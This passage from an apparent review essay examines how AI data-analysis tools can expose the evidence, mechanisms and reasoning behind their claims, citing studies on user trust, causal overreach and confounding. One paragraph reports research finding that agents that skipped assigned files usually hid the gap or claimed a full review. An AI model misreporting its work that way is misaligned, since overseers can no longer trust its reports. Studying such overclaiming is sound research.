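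But the citation display also marked each wrong claim in red, both in the sentence and in the panel. A participant could have identified all four errors from the colour without reading the steps. The researchers placed the marks themselves, so every error had one and no correct claim did. In a real product, a second AI agent would place them, and it would miss some errors. The experiment doesn't show how readers would judge an unmarked wrong claim with a tidy citation, which is the case that matters most for overreliance.

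The code group gives cleaner evidence because nothing in its display marked the errors. Seeing the code and its output lowered the average rating of wrong statements from 1.63 to 0.03. Showing the calculation therefore seems to help by itself, although a rating near zero suggests that people had become unsure about the wrong statements rather than ready to reject them. The comparison with citations is also somewhat unfair to code, because the citation group saw one panel with the steps for one claim, while the code group had to find the relevant lines among four snippets that covered all ten claims.

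The marked errors made the chatbot seem less reliable overall. People in the citation group gave it an average reliability rating of 0.77, compared with 1.80 in the code group (p = .014). Since four in ten of its statements were wrong, the lower rating is probably better calibrated.

Law and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived accuracy, not decisions. People may rate a claim as inaccurate without knowing how to correct it, or as accurate without acting on it. Participants also saw the panel without having to open it, so the experiments can't show how often people would hover over a number in ordinary use. The first two authors, Law and Li, work at Adaptive Machines, a company that builds such tools, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

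### How analysts check an AI's analysis

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. In the scenario, an intern had used the AI to answer a question about a dataset and wasn't sure the answer was right. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and could open, sort and filter the original data, the intermediate tables and the result.

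The researchers recorded 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error. They distinguish between following the procedure to see what the AI did and looking at the data to see whether the numbers make sense. People began with the procedure in 41 of the checks. On 31 occasions someone suspected a problem, and on 17 of these they went on to examine the data.

In one task, the AI had to find the five top-rated Nivea products. It selected rows where the brand was "Nivea" and so missed "Nivea Men", a separate brand in the data. One participant spotted the omission and then filtered the original table to look at particular products. To see the problem, a reader needs the brand names that the filter excluded, because the step "filter by brand: Nivea" appears to match the request. Law and colleagues' panel shows the steps and their results, and would benefit from also listing the excluded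 values.

Following the procedure sometimes led people to the wrong conclusion. Another task was to find how many items bought in November were returned. The intended answer was the number of distinct products, but the AI added up the units. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, saw that the result table matched, and accepted it. The participant missed the error because this check tested only whether the AI had carried out its plan, and the plan itself was wrong.

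Participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI stated its incorrect assumption that a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank that year. Familiarity with Python mattered less than one might expect. One participant who had never used it worked out how he would have answered the question in SQL, a database language, and compared his steps with the AI's.

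The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show which approach catches more errors. Participants were probably more alert than usual, because the tutorial had included a deliberate mistake. They also worked with unfamiliar data and couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions. Still, the observations suggest that a display should let readers move from a step to the rows it affected and back. It is unclear how much of this to show at first. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of systems that draw findings from tables, notes that the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise and the complexity of the task, and that the work it covers doesn't study either systematically.

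### A checklist for the data link

Errors at this link are rarely visible in the output. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an AI agent for data analysis, scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result with no sign of a problem. Four kinds of failure are worth checking for every time.

| Failure | How it could arise in the web shop | Check |
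|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | The manager takes a share of all sessions for a share of carts | Print both counts beside the percentage: 626 of 2,000 |
| Silent filter | "Mobile" leaves out tablets, and the answer doesn't mention it | Show the number of sessions before and after each filter, and the values it dropped |
| Missing records | The log loses some checkout events | Compare the count with one from another system, such as payment records |
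| Source that doesn't support the claim | The cited 31.3% belongs to desktop sessions | Compare the group, period and measure in the cited cell with those in the sentence |

Software can help catch a wrong denominator if the system has to declare both halves of a ratio. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose an "execution contract", a short record that the agent writes before or alongside its query. For revenue per customer, the contract lists the sum of revenue as the numerator and the number of distinct customers as the denominator, and a program can then check that the query uses both. Checking by hand that the percentages in a table add up to 100 is common but less reliable. One of Gu and colleagues' participants said this check would make him feel confident, but in that task the AI had calculated the percentages in the wrong direction, and they still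 added up to 100, along the rows instead of the columns or the reverse.

The written explanation can't be relied on to reveal a silent filter. Dutta and Moharir describe a case in which the text says the analysis excluded trial accounts, but the query includes them. A correct answer doesn't show that the filters were right either, because a faulty query can return the expected number by luck and fail when the data change. Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 database questions under three prompts. It got 20, 22 and 24 right, but 11, 13 and 11 of those answers came from queries that failed the researchers' checks. The numbers are small, and the checks compared each query with a reference query, so they may have penalised some legitimate alternatives.

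Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that catches some bad filters before they run. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the actual values. It does this only with a complete list of the column's values, since a value missing from a preview may appear further down. Across 1,054 tasks, RADAR produced 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. But errors of scope or selection, the most common kind, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% of delivered answers. That makes sense, because a program can check whether a value exists, but not whether the manager meant to count tablets as mobile devices.

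*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) seems to disagree with Yan and colleagues. It found that agents typically select the right data but fail when they plan the calculation or carry it out. The findings may differ partly because the categories do, since the benchmark defines a selection error as querying the wrong source or column, while Yan and colleagues group selection with scope.

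**Missing records.** Records can be lost before or during the analysis. Yan and colleagues show an agent that combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both. One year had no match, so the join dropped it, but the result still looked complete. Counting rows before and after the join would have revealed the loss.

Such a count doesn't help when the records never reached the log. In the web shop, a lost checkout event looks like an abandoned cart. If 5% of all sessions reached checkout without leaving a record, every step in the panel would still be correct, but the true checkout share would be 41% instead of 36%, and the loss at the cart would be 26.3 points instead of 31.3.

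**A number can appear in the data without supporting the claim.** In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers written by AI agents, along with the files from the agents' experiments. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 that lacked support. Of these, 6 were absent from the files and 47 were there but described a different experiment, measure or run. Weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, such mismatches made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds.

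Checking that a number appears somewhere in the files is therefore almost useless. In this study, such a check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker also compares the words around the number with the labels on the matching value. If C is the set of words near the number in the paper and E the set of words that label a value in the files, the score is

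s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when the label is long and generic. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every altered version's score. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the files contained 0.87487 under a label with the words "half chain entropy bits". It didn't certify a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, because the best match was a configuration setting.

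Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the supported numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. But the checker certifies only about a quarter of all numbers. Annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the number, not evidence that it is wrong.

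## Supporting the claimed mechanism and its impact

The data link can pass every check while the mechanism is still a guess. The web shop's log would contain the same 626 lost sessions whether the cause was the delivery charge, a slow page or a payment form that rejects foreign cards.

An explanation that picks one of these causes and leaves out the rest implies more than its evidence supports, even if every statement in it is true. This is harder to catch than a wrong count, which contradicts a record somewhere, because the reader may have nothing in front of her that contradicts a wrong cause.

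### An audit of 14,922 explanations

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models overreach when they explain personal data. They used three datasets, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, which tracked the activity, sleep and mood of American college students through sensors and questionnaires. They selected 829 days on which one of these three measures fell at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. For each, a model received the records for that day and the days just before it, and had to explain what might have contributed to the drop.

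The smallest evidence set contained only activity, sleep and mood. A larger set added signs of phone use and social contact, such as screen time and calls. The largest also included context, such as class deadlines in StudentLife and location in the other two datasets. An "open" prompt placed few constraints on the explanation. A "bounded" prompt told the model to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge gaps, separate observations from interpretations and hedge where the evidence was weak. With three models, there were 18 explanations for each day and 14,922 in all.

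Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as judge and answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. One asks whether it names a cause that the evidence doesn't support, another whether it treats missing data as a sign that nothing happened. The score is

overreach score = questions answered "yes" / 16

The table gives the mean score with the open prompt, then with the bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
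|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

A score of 0.168 means that explanations overreached in an average of 2.7 of the 16 ways. The scores look low partly because four of the questions concern the order of events, which the models almost never got wrong. The next table splits the open-prompt scores by type of overreach and gives the range across the three datasets.

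| Type of overreach | Example | Share of questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Names a trigger that the records don't support | 0.295–0.394 |
| Confidence | Presents a speculation as clear or established | 0.232–0.263 |
| Diagnosis | Infers burnout or distress from low activity | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | Ignores a gap in the records | 0.017–0.035 |
| Timing | Blames a later event for an earlier one | close to 0 |

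The models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a reason for it. In one case, a student's mood score fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5-nano reported the low mood accurately but then gave causes that the records couldn't support. The judge marked seven kinds of overreach.

The bounded prompt cut the average score by 37% to 42%, but it worked much better for GPT-5-nano than for Qwen. It also didn't stop models from speculating after they hedged. For example, Llama wrote that the reason for one student's low activity could not be determined conclusively, then offered interpretations that went beyond the records. One rule in the prompt was also too weak. It told the model not to claim that X caused Y unless the data contained both, which still lets a model present any correlation as causal.

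More evidence didn't reliably improve the open-prompt score, where lower is better. In StudentLife, the score was 0.170 with the least evidence and 0.168 with the most. In GLOBEM, the average fell from 0.164 to 0.125, but Llama's score dropped from 0.123 to 0.016 while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra records can support an explanation but can also make it easier to construct an unsupported one. A deadline near a bad night makes stress a more believable cause without showing that it was the cause. Llama's low score isn't necessarily a success, since an answer that only lists the day's readings scores a perfect zero.

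Another case suggests a gap in the scoring. The records list 25.67 hours of sleep for a day flagged for unusually poor sleep. The most likely explanation is a fault in the data. The judge marked the model's proposed causes as unsupported, but none of the 16 questions covers whether the observation itself is credible.

The scores depend heavily on the automated judge. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all, but that figure measures their agreement with each other, not with the judge. The open prompt also included mild reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty, so a user who only asks "why?" might get worse answers.

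### Do stronger models overreach too?

All three models in the audit were small, so the problem might have been a lack of ability. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four much stronger models: GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He wrote six business scenarios in which a correlation had several possible causes. In one, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

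Each model received every scenario both as a request to examine the data academically and as a request for management advice that the user could present at a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as another factor that could explain the pattern. General phrases such as "please consider carefully" didn't count.

| | Cautious responses, lowest to highest model |
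|---|---|
| Academic question | 91.7% to 100% |
| Request for advice | 6.7% to 18.3% |
| Request for advice, then a prompt to reconsider the causal relationships | 73.3% to 100% |

The models could evidently spot the problem, because they pointed it out after a one-sentence follow-up that named no particular flaw. Five of the scenarios asked for a recommendation or a way to justify one, and only 1 of 200 responses to them was cautious. The sixth asked how the firm should judge the matter, and 34 of 40 responses were cautious. The wording might explain this difference, but Okumura noticed it only afterwards, and with only one scenario of that kind, the subject might explain it equally well.

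The study is small, and its single author used one of the tested models as the judge and checked 50 of its scores himself. The study also scored what the models wrote, not whether their advice changed. But the drop is so large that scoring errors are unlikely to explain it. A product manager asking what to do about abandoned carts is making the kind of request that got the least cautious answers.

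Because no scenario justified a causal claim, a model that always objected would have got a perfect score. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) also tests whether models reject valid causal claims. On its simplest questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected every invalid claim, but GPT-5.2 accepted only 90% of the valid ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 60%. Telling a model to doubt every causal claim would therefore hide some real causes.

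### A delivery fee that seems to cost 90 carts

In an invented example, a web shop compares 600 carts that showed a delivery fee with 600 that didn't. Shoppers abandoned 300 (50%) of the carts with a fee and 210 (35%) of those without. The system reports that the fee drives shoppers away and that dropping it would save 90 carts.

An analyst then splits the carts by basket size.

| | Abandoned with fee | Abandoned without fee |
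|---|---|---|
| Small baskets | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Large baskets | 60 of 200 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All baskets | 300 of 600 (50%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |

Shoppers abandon 60% of small carts and 30% of large ones, whether or not there is a delivery fee. Abandonment is 15 points higher among carts with a fee because two thirds of them are small, compared with one sixth of those without. If the shop charges for delivery mainly on small orders, cart size is a confounder, affecting both who sees the fee and who leaves. When the analyst compares carts of the same size, the fee's apparent effect disappears, and so does the predicted saving of 90 carts.

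The standard correction compares like with like in each group, then averages the differences. With z for basket size,

effect = Σ P(z) · [P(abandon | fee, z) − P(abandon | no fee, z)]

Of the 1,200 carts, 500 were small and 700 large, so

effect = 5/12 · (60% − 60%) + 7/12 · (30% − 30%) = 0

Correcting for basket size is right only if basket size comes before the fee. If the shop had instead offered free delivery in some weeks and shoppers had responded by adding more to their baskets, the fee would lead to smaller baskets, and smaller baskets to more abandonment. The table would look the same, but the 15-point effect would be real, and the correction would wrongly remove it.

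So the analyst can't settle the question from the table alone. They also have to know how the shop decides which carts get a fee, which the session log doesn't record.

### Explanations from a stated causal diagram

A causal diagram can make such assumptions visible, with an arrow from one factor to another meaning that the first affects the second. In *Summarized Causal Explanations For Aggregate Views* (2024), Youngmann, Cafarella and colleagues describe CauSumX, a system that uses such a diagram to explain a table of averages. The user supplies the data and the diagram. The software works out which factors to hold constant, searches for conditions with large positive or negative effects, and picks a short set of explanations that covers most of the groups.

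In one example, a user with survey data from 38,090 people asks why software developers' average salaries differ between countries. For European countries, CauSumX reports that being under 35 with a master's degree has the largest positive effect, about $36,000 a year, and being a student has the largest negative effect, about −$39,000.

The calculation is a version of the formula above, and it needs several assumptions:

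- **No hidden confounders.** Among people who are alike on the factors held constant, who has the degree is unrelated to what they would earn with or without it.
- **Overlap.** Every such group includes some people with the degree and some without. If the web shop charged a fee on all small baskets, nobody could say how small baskets do without one.
- **No spillover.** One person's degree doesn't change another person's salary.

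The data can show whether there is overlap, but not whether the diagram includes every confounder, and a missing one can make the estimate wrong. If someone drew the shop's diagram without basket size, the same method would report the 15-point effect with full statistical confidence. The advantage of the diagram is that a colleague can look at it and say what is missing, which is much harder to do with a paragraph about "delivery fee friction".

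A causal calculation can also produce results that nobody can act on. No policy can make a developer younger, so a manager can't use "under 35" to decide what to change.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues against having a language model draw the causal diagram, because readers then can't tell whether an arrow rests on data or on associations the model picked up from text. It proposes that AI agents inspect data and explain methods, while causal claims rest on data, stated assumptions, formal algorithms and expert decisions. This division of work seems right for the final diagram, but a model can still usefully suggest confounders for a person to consider. In Okumura's study, models given the follow-up prompt named several confounders without any hints.

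### Readers see causes in charts

A chart may lead readers to infer a cause even if the text is careful. Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, showed 136 people the same invented data in four formats, with varying labels. One version linked eating breakfast to school grades, and another linked spending on sports events to fitness. Participants wrote down their conclusions, then rated their agreement with a causal statement from 0 to 100.

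| Format | Mean agreement with the causal statement | Trials with a causal conclusion in the written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart with two bars | 76.6 | 33.8% |
| Text comparing two groups | 71.3 | 39.0% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18.4% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 20.6% |

Agreement was high in every format. Some of it was reasonable, because one of the four topics was smoking and lung cancer, and the causal statement on that topic is true. The statement's prior plausibility affected agreement far more than the chart did. That is a concern for automated analysis, since language models are good at producing plausible causes.

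A second experiment, with 129 people, removed the topics and labelled the variables X and Y. Charts that divided the data into two groups got a mean causal rating of 84.8, compared with 63.7 for charts with sixteen groups. But ratings of the correlation fell too, from 92.3 to 69.8. The busier charts may simply have made the pattern harder to see, so splitting data into more groups isn't a reliable way to stop people reading correlation as causation.

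*Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) also reports that people tend to treat whatever variable divides the groups in a simple chart as a cause. A chart of the shop's results with one bar for "fee" and one for "no fee" could easily lead readers to think the fee caused the difference. With separate bars for small and large baskets, four in all, readers could see that the fee makes no difference within either size.

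Software can look for such comparisons automatically. *Beyond Correlation* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2024) uses the example of coffee drinkers whose grades differ from those of other students. The paper's tool picks out the non-drinkers who most resemble the coffee drinkers in other ways. If those two groups have similar grades, coffee is probably not the reason for the overall difference.

In a test of the tool, 20 people had to find the five strongest causes of mortality risk in artificial health data. Those who used the like-for-like comparison found on average 1.4 more of the five than those who used ordinary correlations. They were no more confident, though, so their confidence didn't reflect their better answers. The tool also listed the variables in order of its own score, so some participants may just have followed a better list.

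### What a mechanism link should state

The delivery-fee claim would have been much easier to challenge if the system had listed the other possible causes and what each would look like in the data. The alternative causes below are adapted to the shop from the kinds of problem that Okumura built into his scenarios.

| Rival to "the fee drives shoppers away" | What the shop would see if the rival were right |
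|---|---|
| Small baskets attract both the fee and more abandonment | Equal abandonment with and without the fee, within each basket size |
| The site slowed down in the week the fee began | Abandonment rose just as much for orders exempt from the fee |
| The shop added the fee to products that were already selling badly | Abandonment of those products was high before the fee |
| The log loses checkout events for some orders with a fee | Payments that have no matching checkout event |

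A claim about a mechanism should also come with a result that would count against it. For the fee, that result might be that shoppers abandon baskets of the same size equally often with and without a fee. An analyst can then test the claim in an hour. If nobody can name such a result, the display should present the cause as a suggestion.

Rival explanations can also both be true. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simulated systems that had stopped working properly, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The agent could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a fix. When two independent causes each explained part of the problem, no model repaired more than 6% of the systems, because the agents rarely recommended fixing both. Finding one cause doesn't rule out others, so a display should show roughly how much of the pattern its proposed cause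 explains.

If the display lists a rival explanation as ruled out, it should link to the test, because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents skipped some of the files they had to review, 80.4% of their final reports hid the gap or claimed a full review. Readers are also poor at noticing a missing step.

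Finally, the link should state what kind of support it has.

**A comparison** uses existing records, like the table of baskets. It is quick and takes few resources, but it depends on having measured the right confounders. The display should name the factors the comparison held constant.

**An experiment** assigns the fee at random, so confounders such as basket size even out between the two groups. In the invented example, if the fee affects neither baskets nor abandonment, both groups should lose about 42.5% of their carts. If free delivery leads people to buy more, the group without a fee will have larger baskets and lose fewer of them.

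**Background knowledge** is evidence from elsewhere, such as studies of other shops or a designer's experience. It can make a cause worth testing, but the display shouldn't present it as a finding from the shop's own data.

Even an experiment may support a claimed effect without showing why it occurs. If a randomized trial found that dropping the fee reduced cart abandonment, shoppers might have disliked the price, or the fee might have added a confusing extra step to the page.

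AI agents often find a working fix but explain the cause incorrectly. Chen and colleagues checked both the recommended fix and the agent's account of the cause, and only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account. In its first run, Claude Opus 5.5 found a working fix for 39% of the systems, but it both found a fix and explained the cause correctly for just 17% of the systems. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, did both for 43% of systems on average.

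The test is harder than most real work in one respect, because the researchers assigned the controls' roles at random, which made background knowledge useless. It also sets a demanding standard for a correct explanation, since the agent has to identify a signal of the hidden cause, the misleading correlations and the direction of each effect. Still, the gap means that a successful fix is weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it. This matters when the shop wants to use the explanation elsewhere, for instance to redesign its fees in another country.

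For the web shop, a well-supported mechanism link might read: "A comparison of 1,200 carts doesn't support the idea that the delivery fee puts shoppers off. Shoppers abandon baskets of the same size equally often with and without a fee. We have not tested slow pages or rejected cards, and we have run no experiment."

### Baseline, counterfactual and range

An impact claim compares two futures, and only one of them will happen. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised. For the shop, the statement concerns the 600 carts that showed a fee: if they hadn't, how many would shoppers have abandoned? The average effect on the carts that actually had the fee is

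E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the cart showed a fee, Y(1) is the outcome with the fee and Y(0) the outcome without it. Here Y is 1 for an abandoned cart and 0 otherwise. The shop observed Y(1) for these carts but has to estimate Y(0) from others.

**The baseline** is what happens with no change. It should include a count over a stated period as well as a percentage. In this example, 300 of 600 carts were abandoned, or 50%.

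**The counterfactual** is what would happen to the same carts after the change. The system borrowed the 35% rate from carts without a fee and got 210, but those were mostly large baskets. Applying the no-fee rate for each size to the carts that had the fee gives

400 × 60% + 200 × 30% = 300

The estimated saving is therefore 300 − 300 = 0, not 90.

**The range** shows how far the estimate could be off. For the original claim, the usual 95% interval is

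90 ± 1.96 × 600 × √(0.50 × 0.50/600 + 0.35 × 0.65/600) = 90 ± 33

or 57 to 123 carts. This looks reassuring, because even the low end is well above zero. But the interval covers only chance variation between carts and takes no account of confounding. The like-for-like estimate has an interval of roughly −45 to +45 carts. It is wider mainly because only 100 small baskets had no fee, so the shop knows less about how they behave.

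If the team can't agree on whether basket size is a confounder or a result of the fee, the display should give both estimates with the assumption behind each. An average of "about 45 carts" would describe neither case. A randomized trial would settle the disagreement.

The impact link also has to describe the change precisely. Comparing carts with and without a fee provides evidence about dropping the fee, but little about showing the same fee earlier, which was the action first proposed for this shop.

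Costs can reverse the conclusion as well. Suppose the fee is $4, delivery costs the shop the same amount, and each order earns $15 before delivery. If dropping the fee did save 90 carts, the extra orders would bring in 90 × $11, or $990. But the shop would also have to pay $1,200 to deliver the 300 orders it was getting anyway. It would lose $210 overall, and would need about 109 extra orders instead of 90 to break even.

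Some systems give a figure that can be mistaken for an impact estimate. For example, a model that predicts which shoppers will leave might rate a cart "low risk" if the fee is taken out. Shmueli and colleagues point out that such explanations describe how a model's prediction changes with its inputs, and that the model may rely on correlations that aren't causal. A model trained on the shop's fee records without basket sizes would predict less abandonment for every cart without the fee, even if removing the fee had no effect.

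## Choosing between a bare answer, a summary and the full reasoning

A chatbot that has analysed the web shop's log could reply with one sentence, a paragraph of reasons or several pages of reasoning trace. More text gives the manager more to check, but it takes longer to read and may persuade her of a wrong conclusion. In most experiments so far, showing reasons made people trust or follow the system more, but it improved their decisions in only some experiments.

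### Ten law-school questions

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people an AI chat window and ten logic questions modelled on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI got five right. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per question. One group saw only its answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer, and the rest saw the full reasoning trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated their own scores.

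| Group average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summary made no detectable difference to scores (p = .64), but people who saw it trusted the AI more than people who saw only the answer (p = .011). The full-trace group scored lower than both other groups (p < .001) but trusted the AI about as much as the summary group.

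People with the full trace overestimated their scores most because they did worse than the other groups, not because their estimates were higher. In every group, people's estimates were barely correlated with their actual scores (about 0.1 or less). Confidence in individual answers was only slightly better as a guide. On a scale of 0 to 100, people were 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this gap didn't differ significantly between the groups.

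The scores also give a minimum for discrimination, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong outputs. With five right and five wrong answers from the AI,

discrimination ≥ score / 5 − 1

Someone who copied every answer would score 5 and have a discrimination of zero. If the AI gave the same answers in the chat as in the screening, discrimination was at least 24 points with only the answer, 22 with the summary and 9 with the full trace. These are minimums because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose another wrong option.

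Both kinds of reasoning made the chat more enjoyable, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated themselves more. Trust had no clear link with overestimation after controlling for enjoyment. The researchers suggest that people take a smooth exchange as a sign of their own competence, which is plausible but rests on a correlation. Participants may also simply have relied too much on the AI. In their comments, about 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group described using it as their main source of answers. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, described working out their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's reasoning.

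### Two other differences in the full-trace group

The lower score with the full trace may be due to a change of model more than to the amount of text. GPT-5 supplied the bare answers and the summaries, but its full traces aren't public, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. Both models got five of the ten questions right, but their writing may have differed, and a confusing trace could mislead people more than a clear one of the same length.

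The button for revealing the answer is also a problem, because the summary group saw the reasoning and the answer together, while the full-trace group had to read the trace before deciding whether to reveal the answer. This could have hurt the full-trace group, since anyone who skipped the button had to work out the AI's answer from a long trace. Fernandes and colleagues wanted people to form a tentative answer of their own, which they argue should have helped.

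The comparison between the summary and the bare answer avoids both problems, because GPT-5 produced both and neither group had a button. However, only people who saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness after every question, which may have affected their later trust ratings. The effect of a full trace is less certain. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared one model's traces with summaries of them and found that readers' judgements were no less accurate with the full traces.

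### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

A manager may know something the session log doesn't record, such as that the shop's South African courier was on strike that month. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning affects how well people use such knowledge.

In the experiment, 752 participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 20 candidates from ratings of education and experience. For the next 20 candidates, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined who was worth hiring. The AI never saw that rating, and the researchers told participants so. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The recommendation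 came with no reasoning, one paragraph of reasoning ("brief") or three lines of argument ("extensive").

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The extra rating made all three groups more accurate and less willing to agree with the AI. But people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often than people who didn't, and the extra rating improved their accuracy less. Over 20 candidates, extensive reasoning led to about one more agreement with the AI and reduced the gain from the extra rating by about two thirds of a correct decision. These effects are small for any one person, but they would add up for a firm that makes thousands of such decisions.

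The smaller gain may come partly from a higher starting point. The gain is accuracy on the second 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20. Chen, Gao and Liang say reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. The agreement figures don't have this problem, because they compare the groups on the same half of the task.

Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they earned money if that answer was right. This should have kept the recommendation from shaping their first impression, but it didn't stop them from changing their minds a few seconds later. Participants who disagreed with the AI could read its reasons on the screen, but they had recorded only their own decision, not their reasons for it. The experiment didn't prompt them to check whether the AI's argument still held once they considered personality fit.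 They also never learned which decisions were right, so they couldn't discover that they were giving in too often. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it does show that asking for a decision first isn't enough to prevent the problem, even when people know exactly what the AI is missing.

The researchers had a language model rewrite Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning before displaying it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, told in the first person as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they asked for a single clear argument and ruled out phrases such as "difficult to decide". Both versions are closer to one-sided summaries than to full reasoning, so the study can't show what effect a raw trace would have had.

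The rewriting may also have hidden a useful warning. In the list of past decisions given to the AI, two candidates had the same ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but the firm had hired one and rejected the other. Something else must have mattered, and participants knew what it was. A summary that highlighted these conflicting decisions might have helped them use that knowledge instead of leading them to neglect it.

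### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Sources have a different effect from explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot, half of them correct. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
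|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more likely. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report a significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers only for sources. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

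An explanation also made people less inclined to look further. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer with no sources, 65.3% of people said they would probably ask a follow-up question after seeing the bare answer, compared with 27.6% after seeing an explanation.

Most people (189 of the 308) didn't click on any source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. However, the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and fake or irrelevant ones could easily have the opposite effect.

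Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. People agreed with these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Some of the difference could come from the questions themselves, since there were only three and the researchers didn't choose them at random. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with summaries, because if the software that shortens a trace also removes its contradictions, readers lose one of the few signs of error they could spot without outside help.

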